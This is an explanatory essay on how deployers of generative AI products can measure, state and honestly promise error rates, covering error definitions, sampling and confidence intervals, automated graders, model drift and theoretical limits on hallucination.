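# What Deployers Can Honestly Promise About the Error Rates of Generative AI Products

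## What does it mean to promise an error rate?

Generative AI products write text that is mostly right but sometimes wrong, and a company that offers one to customers eventually has to say how often it is wrong. An *error rate* is the share of outputs, from a stated population of uses, that are wrong by a stated definition. Companies' public answers vary widely. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries to hospitals, advertised a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000, while other companies say in their terms of use that their chatbot is "for entertainment purposes only".

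The *developer* is the company that trains the underlying model. The *deployer* is the business that offers an AI product to its own customers or staff, and the *user* is the person who types the question and acts on the reply. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act defines these roles slightly differently. Under Article 3, a deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority for more than personal purposes, but a business that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is a "provider". A shop that commissions an assistant and brands it may therefore have a provider's duties in the EU.

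Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that answers 100,000 customer questions a month. The shop rents the model from a developer, connects it to the shop's help pages and order records, and lets it start returns and issue refunds. An error rate of 1% would mean 1,000 wrong answers a month, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean one. The developer has tested the model, but only on the developer's own prompts and without the shop's documents. The shop has the logs, but a customer sees a handful of replies at most, which is too few to work out an error rate.

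### The kinds of error

Responses are easy to mark when a question has a single right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* classes each response to such a question as accurate, an error, or an *abstention*, where the model declines to answer. Customers' questions rarely have a single right answer. "Can I send back headphones I opened last week?" has hundreds of acceptable replies, which vary in length and detail. One reply may get the deadline right, get the return address wrong and leave out the restocking fee. Whether it is wrong depends on which faults count as errors.

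The most familiar fault is a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but definitions vary a good deal. For medical chatbots, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes seven categories under the term, among them faulty reasoning, misrepresented references and failure to follow instructions. A vendor that counts only invented facts will report a lower "hallucination rate" for the same replies than one that counts all seven.

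An omission leaves no false sentence for a reviewer to find. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as missing information that the reference text contained and that the patient needed for safe care. The shop's equivalent is the missing restocking fee. Omissions can outnumber inventions. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a hallucination rate of 20.6% and an omission rate of 24.5% for its stroke-treatment system.

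A reply can also be true but cite a page that does not support it, so a careful user cannot confirm it. For the European Broadcasting Union's report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 replies from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found significant problems with sources in 31% of replies and with accuracy in 20%.

An assistant with access to accounts can write a correct reply and still take the wrong action. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, ran sixteen systems through 555 simulated business tasks and checked both the replies and the resulting records. In one run the reply passed, but the agent had processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems, 650 runs passed the reply check but failed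 the full test. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas, with an average success rate of 56%, compared with 77% for the next hardest.

A single reply cannot reveal that a system is inconsistent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that processes returns. On some attempts it confirms receipt of the item, restocks it and refunds the customer, and on others it only issues the refund. The best system that Banerjee and colleagues tested succeeded on an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds, but on only 78.2% in all three. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues used 544 questions that are easy for people. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when success meant getting four closely related questions right four times each. The researchers had kept only questions that some earlier model had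 failed, so neither result shows how often the models would be right in everyday use.

Two assistants with the same error rate can differ greatly in how predictable their errors are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times, taking *p* as the share of runs that succeed, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. If two assistants are each right 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of questions, its *p* is 0 or 1 on every question and its consistency is 1. If the other fails one time in ten on every question, its *p* is always 0.9 and its consistency is 0.64. The shop can send the first assistant's weak topics to staff, but it can't do this with the second, because its errors are spread evenly across all topics.

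### One reply, several counts

Having settled what a fault is, the shop must still choose what to count. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight legal assistants that search a body of law and then write an answer from the passages they find. The researchers split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that a reader could check separately. They then counted in two ways: with every claim that lacked support in the reference answer as an error, and with only those claims that the reference contradicted. For one assistant, built on GPT-5 and answering 149 questions about European data protection law, the results were these:

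| | Unsupported and contradicted claims count | Only contradicted claims count |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Share of answers with at least one | 20.1% | 10.7% |

All four numbers are true of the same answers. The rows differ because the average answer held 17.9 claims, which gave it many chances to go wrong. The gap would be wider if the errors were spread more evenly, but half of the 30 faulty answers contained more than one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of questions about documents, found that Google's Gemini averaged four hallucinations in each reply that had any.

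The choice of definition can reverse a comparison between products. With a different search method, 36.2% of the GPT-5 assistant's answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 21.5% for an assistant built on the older Mixtral model. When only contradicted claims counted as errors, the GPT-5 assistant had the lower rate, at 5.3% against 10.7%.

Each unit can also make a product look better than it is in its own way. Accuracy per claim can rise because a model makes fewer and less informative claims. *HalluHard* (2026), a test built on three-turn conversations, samples a fixed number of claims from each reply to try to limit this problem. Padding replies with safe truths lowers the share of wrong claims without correcting any of them. Shorter replies lower the share of wrong replies, but they may leave more out.

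Customers experience whole conversations rather than single replies. Suppose the assistant's 100,000 replies fall into 20,000 conversations of five, and 2% of replies, or 2,000, are wrong. The share of conversations with a wrong reply could be anywhere from 2%, if the wrong replies fall five to a conversation, to 10%, if each falls in a different conversation. The shop can't tell where it is in that range from the reply-level rate alone.

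An error rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. The journalists in the EBU study found a significant issue in 45% of replies and an issue of some kind in 81%. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, at GPT-5's launch in 2025, 9.6% of its main model's claims were incorrect and 11.6% of its replies contained a major incorrect claim. With six or seven claims per reply, I would expect a larger gap between those figures, and the restriction to major errors probably explains much of why it is small. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation of an agent's rules by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On that scale, 1,000 trivial slips weigh as much as 250 grave ones. The weights are a judgement, and the researchers keep this safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare,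 catastrophic failures.

### The five parts of a stated rate

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates for AI summaries of medical text ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. With a range that wide, readers can interpret an error rate only if they also know what counts as an error, what unit is being counted, which uses were covered, the period and model version, and who checked. For the shop, a complete statement might read: "In October 2026, two trained reviewers read 2,000 replies, drawn at random from all customer questions to the model version then in service, and found a false statement about price, delivery or returns in 36 of them, or 1.8%." The advertising claim "98% accurate" leaves out all of these details.

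The population matters because questions differ so much in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU journalists found significant issues in 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of replies about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Developers often deliberately test on hard cases. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published test report on the model, uses conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and OpenAI warns that true rates in production should be much lower. The choice of population can also make the error rate look low. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% in five subject areas, including tax and law, for prompts typical of ChatGPT and with web browsing switched on. A deployer cannot use that figure for a support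 assistant that reads only a shop's help pages.

Model versions change quickly, and not always under a new name. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new model's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's coding product kept using a July version also called GPT-5.6 Sol, so a deployer that quotes an error rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" has not specified which version it means.

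Much of this grading is done by an *automated grader*, a model or program that judges whether another model's output is correct. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that the models that detected errors "may make errors themselves". People miss errors too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars who reviewed answers about research papers rarely noticed invented citation details; one did so by chance, on seeing a mistake in their own name. Once the scholars had a checklist of error types, kinds of hallucination were among the errors they reported most often. A checker's instructions can therefore affect the measured error rate as much as the checker's expertise.

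A deployer that picks the definition after seeing the results can choose between 0.9% and 20.1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has a sensible safeguard against this. Testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and report each measure separately instead of blending them into one score.

### The kinds of promise

A complete error rate is only one of the assurances a deployer can offer, and these assurances differ in what would count as breaking them.

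| Kind of promise | How the shop might word it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fact about the past | "In October, reviewers found a false statement in 1.8% of sampled replies." | A miscount, or a sample that was not random |
| Statistical guarantee about future cases | "On average, at most 2% of replies will contain a false statement, provided that new questions resemble the ones we tested." | A long-run average above 2% while the condition holds |
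| Contractual promise with a remedy | "If the assistant gives you too late a return deadline, we will honour it." | A refusal to honour the deadline |
| Promise about process | "A member of staff approves every refund above $200." | One such refund without approval |
| Warning | "Replies may contain mistakes." | Nothing |

An error rate measured in October is not a promise about November, though most readers will take it as a forecast. A statistical guarantee does cover the future, but only on average and under its stated condition. Conformal prediction, for example, uses checked past examples to set a cut-off with a guaranteed average error probability. A single wrong answer can't disprove such a guarantee, so a customer who receives one has no complaint under it.

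The shop can make the contractual promise, by contrast, in good faith while expecting errors every day, because it agrees to cover their cost, not to prevent them. A promise about process is the easiest to keep, since the shop controls its staff procedures more directly than a model's output. But a person who approves an output can still miss a mistake, as the scholars with the invented citations found. With a warning, the shop leaves customers to check the output themselves.

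### A test of honesty

An assurance about errors is honest if it is true, the speaker has evidence for it, the audience will understand it as the speaker means it, and the speaker withdraws it when it stops being true. Sincerity alone is not enough. A shop that guesses "under 2%" and happens to be right still should not have made the claim, because it had no evidence. If a shop has good evidence for a figure that turns out to be wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, but it becomes dishonest if it keeps publishing the figure after learning of the error.

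The condition about the audience is the easiest to fail with accurate numbers. If the shop's assistant had performed like the legal assistant built on GPT-5, "1.5% of claims are unsupported" would have been correct, but most shoppers would have taken it to mean 1,500 bad replies in 100,000, when the real number was about 20,000. Warnings can mislead in the same way. "Replies may contain mistakes" is true of any assistant, but if the shop's audit has found a mistake in every fifth reply, "may" suggests that mistakes are much rarer than the shop knows they are.

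Withdrawing a figure takes some organisation, because it can go out of date even if the deployer doesn't change the assistant. The developer may replace the model, or a new product line may bring in questions that nobody tested, and then October's 1.8% no longer describes the assistant that customers are using. The shop then has to take the number down or leave it up with its date and model version. Sometimes the measurement was wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI found that it had misconfigured a health test of GPT-6 Astra, so it replaced the published scores and added a dated note of the change at the top of the document.

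## Can the error rate of open-ended output be measured well enough to state?

One reviewer can measure a shop's error rate of one or two percent in little more than a week. To confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, the shop would have to read every reply its assistant sent over three months and find no errors.

### Drawing and checking a sample

The shop first uses a random number generator to pick 600 replies from the log of all 100,000 in October. Each reply needs the same chance of selection, including those from conversations that the customer abandoned. Complaints can't replace this sample, because a customer who gets a plausible but wrong return deadline may not find out until the shop refuses the parcel. Test questions written by staff are not much better, since staff know the help pages and tend to repeat the wording used there.

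Reviewers need a written definition of an error before they start reading. The journalists in the EBU study called an inaccuracy significant only if it could materially mislead a reader. They judged each reply against the facts on the day the assistant gave it, without knowing which assistant had written it. The shop would likewise check each reply against the returns policy in force when the reply was given. The broadcasters' project teams also rechecked every significant problem a journalist had recorded. This catches false alarms but not errors the first reader missed, so the shop should also have a second person reread some of the replies that passed.

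### From a count to an interval

Suppose the reviewers find 12 wrong replies among the 600, or 2%. Another random 600 might have contained 8 or 17. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in at least 95% of such samples. Here it runs from about 1.0% to 3.5%. A sample of 600 would contain 12 or more errors only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.0%, and 12 or fewer about as rarely if it were 3.5%. So the assistant probably gave between 1,000 and 3,500 wrong replies in October.

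Checking more replies narrows the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many, because the standard error of a measured share *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of replies. With 48 errors in 2,400 replies, the rate is still 2%, and the interval is 1.5% to 2.6%. For the earlier example of 36 errors in 2,000 replies, the interval is about 1.3% to 2.5%. The shop could publish "1.8%" with that interval, but it could not promise "under 2%".

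These calculations treat each reply as an independent draw. If the shop instead picks 120 conversations and reads all five replies in each, it learns less, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in several replies. Statisticians allow for this with a *design effect* of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of replies per conversation and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. If *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 600 replies provide only as much information as about 333 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.8% to 4.2%.

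Many published error rates come with no interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Arawjo also ran simulations of tests with fewer than 100 cases, and advises against computing their intervals with the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the same data many times.

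### When no errors turn up

A sample without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent replies are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. If the shop reads 600 replies and finds nothing wrong, it can claim an error rate below 0.5%, which still allows for up to 500 wrong replies a month.

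To claim fewer than 1 error in 100,000, the shop must check 300,000 replies and find no errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading, or about 14 years for one full-time reviewer. One error in the sample raises the requirement to about 474,000 replies. The assistant would also have to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were 1 in 200,000, a sample of 300,000 would have no errors only 22% of the time.

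Reviewers' mistakes matter more at this scale. If they wrongly fault one correct reply in 1,000, they will report about 300 errors in 300,000 correct replies. A company that advertises such a low rate, as Pieces Technologies did before its settlement with the Texas attorney general, therefore needs very accurate reviewers as well as a very large sample.

Even if the shop checked all 100,000 October replies and found none wrong, it would know the exact error rate only for October. For November, it could claim only an error rate below 3 in 100,000, and only if nothing changed.

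### When a model does the checking

An automated grader can mark all 100,000 replies, but its mistakes distort the result. Its *sensitivity* is the share of wrong replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct replies that it passes. Suppose these are 80% and 97%, and the grader flags 5% of the month's replies. Some of those flags are real errors and others are false alarms:

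flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives the correction:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. The grader catches about 2,080 of the roughly 2,600 wrong replies and misses about 520. It also flags about 2,920 correct ones. It agrees with human reviewers on 96.6% of replies, but its raw figure of 5% is almost twice the true error rate.

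The formula comes from 1978 research on imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders and shows that the raw figure can overstate or understate the true rate. With the shop's grader, it overstates true rates below 13% and understates those above.

At low error rates, the corrected figure depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the same 5% flag rate would mean an error rate of 1.3%, and at 98% it would mean 3.8%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 correct replies, more than the 600 replies in the original sample.

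*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine a large set of automated grades with a small set of human ones. It takes the grader's error rate for all replies and subtracts the grader's average overestimate in the hand-checked sample. If the grader flags 5% of all replies, but flags 5.5% of a sample in which people find 3% wrong, the method subtracts the 2.5-point excess from 5% and gives an estimate of 2.5%. A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its grades predict the human verdicts poorly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the sensitivity and specificity correction.

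Their formulas make it possible to compare the methods for the shop. Suppose the grader marks all 100,000 replies, people check a random 600, and the true rate is 2.6%:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 600 human checks alone | ±1.3 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±1.1 points |

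Two of the three methods that use the grader give less precise estimates than ignoring it. The tuned version helps, but only about as much as checking another 280 replies by hand. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The shop's grader scores about 0.32. A grader is more useful when errors are common or when it raises few false alarms.

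A correction also has to fit the replies it is applied to. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity correction stays unbiased when the mix of replies changes, provided that the grader's verdict depends only on whether a reply is right. Prediction-powered inference lacks this protection. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found, using biology questions from a standard test, that the condition on the grader's verdict can fail badly when the model behind the replies changes. Fiedler scored graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives a perfect grader 1 and a coin toss 0. One grader scored 0.53 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better one look worse, and the result appeared statistically reliable. When the developer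 replaces the model, the shop therefore needs to recheck the grader as well as the assistant.

### How a figure goes out of date

A change in what customers ask can double the error rate. Suppose 90% of October's questions are routine and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 10% concern faulty goods and have an error rate of 11%. The overall rate is 2%. If a product recall raises the share of questions about faulty goods to 30% in November, the overall rate rises to 4%.

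Developers can also replace a model within months. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions but could not include it in the final test, because by then requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The EBU's broadcasters collected ChatGPT's replies in May and June 2025, when the free version ran on GPT-4o. When the report came out in October, the default was a basic version of GPT-5.

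The error rate depends on a model's settings as well as its version. With many models, the deployer can choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and less reasoning costs less. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.7% right at its highest reasoning setting and 79.3% at its lowest. A deployer that lowers this setting to save money therefore changes the error rate, even though the model's name stays the same.

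An average can also hide errors that cluster. One outdated help page might produce the same wrong answer hundreds of times in a weekend and none for the rest of the month. Switching to a different model may not help with a question that is hard for all of them. In one group of four closely related spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed on the same version. A grader from another developer could also make the same mistake as the assistant it checks.

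A random sample of ordinary use is also a poor guide to what people can do when they try to make the assistant fail. A customer who finds wording that gets an undeserved refund will probably use it again, and may post it online. A fault that appeared once in October could appear every day in November. The shop has to test for deliberate misuse separately and should not average the results into its ordinary error rate.

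Regular sampling would reveal some of these changes, but slowly if the samples are small. If the shop checks 150 replies a week, it should expect to find three errors when the error rate is 2% and six when it is 4%. Even if the rate stays at 2%, the sample will contain six or more errors about one week in twelve, so a single bad week is weak evidence that the rate has doubled. A shop that publishes a figure should also recheck it whenever it learns of a new model, setting or returns policy.

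### Long tasks

An assistant that processes a return has to get a series of steps right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and the assistant can't recover from a mistake, it completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of 20-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

Small differences in accuracy therefore become large ones when every answer has to be correct. In the earlier comparison of single tries with consistent success, Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times and calculated the chance that four answers to each of four related questions would all be correct. On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. On the stricter measure, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points.

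Real failures are not fully independent. For the twelve best models, the strict scores were 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than independence would predict, because failures on related questions tended to occur together. The simple calculation may be further off for the steps of a single task, since an agent can correct an earlier mistake or build on it and make things worse. The 82% is a useful warning, but the shop should count how many returns its assistant completes correctly instead of multiplying step rates.

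### Why published figures can't be compared

In April 2026, Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, described a test of Google's AI Overviews, the search summaries that are also the subject of a Munich court ruling. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran the test for the *New York Times*. Its result looks very different from those of the EBU and of Kelly and colleagues, but so does its method:

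| | EBU | Webb | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 news questions based on real searches | SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 hard factual questions | 544 easy questions that some earlier model had failed |
| Systems | Free versions of four assistants | AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 | 18 models without web search |
| Checker | 271 journalists | GPT-5 for correctness, Oumi's own model for sources | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
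| Result | 45% of replies had a significant problem | 91% of overviews had the correct answer | Top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try |

The 45% headline figure in the EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) covers much more than false statements, because a reply could count towards it just for citing no source. Gemini also pulled the average up, with a significant problem in 76% of its replies, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

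The test differed from ordinary use, although the broadcasters did not pick questions to trip the assistants up. They asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, and those broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. The sample was also narrow. Its 2,709 replies answered just 30 questions, so they are much weaker evidence about news questions in general than the same number of independent replies, which would give an interval of about two points either side of 45%. The comparison over time is more useful. In the BBC's sample, the share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one, although the questions had changed.

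The 91% for AI Overviews measures only whether the summary answered the question correctly. When Oumi also required the cited sources to support every claim, the share fell to 39%. Oumi could assess only 1,609 overviews from 4,326 searches because it excluded those whose cited passages it could not retrieve. It checked its source-grading model by hand on 25 correct overviews, containing about 75 claims, and found no false positives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be up to 4% of claims, but that is far too low to explain why the model judged a third of all claims unsupported. A larger doubt is that Oumi may not have had all the text Gemini used, since some of those claims may have rested on other parts of the cited pages.

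Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for, and told The Decoder that the study has "serious holes". Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three points of their original results on a version of the test that Google has corrected. That addresses the complaint about wrong answers but not the one about realistic searches. The second complaint also applies to an estimate by Search Engine Land, which applied the error rate to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The estimate would be right only if every search produced an overview and typical searches were as hard as SimpleQA.

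Oumi's test also shows why deployers can't summarise an update with one number. On 158 questions that Oumi could assess with both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

The text-only results from Kelly and colleagues' test are the most relevant to a support assistant. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure of consistency for text-only questions, compared with 64% to 89% for questions with images. Misread images caused 73% of all wrong answers. People working without a calculator or web search answered 80.3% of the candidate questions correctly. They scored 90.8% on the final test, but only because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved.

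Developers' own figures do not give a deployer an error rate for its own customers. OpenAI's hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra uses hard cases, and its roughly 60% improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol is relative to an older model. A 60% improvement could be a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

### Accuracy in use

A system can give good answers in a test and still leave its users no better off. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK were given descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant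 used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

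The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. Wording also affected the model's advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

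These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, so a high score on such tests would not show that a newer model had fixed the problem.

The shop could have the same problem with a customer who asks about returning headphones but doesn't mention that they came from a clearance sale. The assistant gives the normal deadline, a reviewer marks the reply correct, and the customer sends the headphones back too late. To count cases like this, the shop has to follow a sample of customers after the conversation and find out whether their returns went through.

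## Can anyone promise that there will be no errors?

Sampling can never show that an assistant makes no errors, so a company that promises none needs some other basis. For free text, there are mathematical reasons to doubt that a model can answer every question correctly. For a few narrow properties, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in its source, a program can check every reply before the customer sees it, so the company can keep a promise of no errors of that kind.

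### Facts that appear only once

A language model first learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model which does this well will state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if every document is true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what one woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. It applies to *calibrated* models, which means that statements the model produces with a probability of one in a million must each make up, on average, one in a million statements in real text.

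Some facts in real text are missing from the training data. A calibrated model assigns about the right total probability to statements absent from that data, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. The false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that probability falls on false statements.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this probability: take the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If many facts appear only once, the collection has probably missed many others altogether. With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is:

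hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and each fact has many false alternatives. If half of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunch reports it writes.

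The bound assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound also needs an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. Without this assumption, the error term grows with the training set until the bound no longer rules anything out.

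The bound also does not cover arithmetic, or facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles. Models get these wrong for other reasons. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models did not match a real case, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, while GPT-4o cited more obscure ones, so rarity alone does not explain the invented cases.

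### Judging and guessing

Kalai and Vempala extended this work with two colleagues in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), which relates writing to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. The model serves as the judge: it accepts a statement if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. For any pretrained model,

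error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake, each of which concerns half of the test (hence the factor of 2). Every falsehood that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*| under the model, so the share of falsehoods accepted can't exceed the probability that the model produces an accepted one. Apart from *δ*, the statements that the judge rejects must be as common in the model's output as in real text. Valid ones can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the rejected statements in the output must be falsehoods.

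A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that misjudges 10% of the test will give a wrong date at least 2 × 10% − 2/364 − *δ* of the time, or about 19.5% − *δ*. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities.

The paper also extends the earlier bound to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but only 0.5 with a billion.

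These results describe models straight after pretraining. Developers train them further, which can reduce errors but worsen calibration. The researchers argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because the industry's tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average, and the model scores better by abstaining.

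### The cost of abstaining

Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's researchers describe a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality still holds for this system because it is badly calibrated and *δ* is large.

The difficulty is keeping the system useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system that abstains on every input trivially avoids hallucination. The shop's assistant could do the same by passing every question to staff.

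Models also often answer when they should abstain. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested systems on 5,314 questions about which of several rulings a court was citing. Every question included the option "none of these", and Demir removed the right ruling from 1,670 of them. On those 1,670, six generative models still picked a ruling 38% to 86% of the time. The most cautious system, Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But it also wrongly abstained on 26% of the questions that still included the right ruling, compared with under 8% for each generative model. Conformal prediction can set the point at which a system abstains so that average error stays below a chosen limit, but the limit has to be above zero to be useful.

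### What a program can check

A deployer can promise zero errors of a given kind if a program can decide with certainty whether an output contains such an error, and blocks every output that does. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a source document it has been given, since anyone who can detect such mistakes can filter them out. The promise covers only the kind of error checked, and it holds only if the checking program and its data are right. The deployer also needs a plan for blocked replies, such as a second attempt or a handover to staff.

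The simplest property is format. Software can restrict a model at each step to text that fits a template, so that every completed refund request contains an order number, an amount and a date. Any of these details can still be wrong. Demir forced the generative models to reply with the letter of one option, but they still chose wrong rulings. The shop could add a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid. That would prevent one costly error, but some customers would still get refunds they weren't owed.

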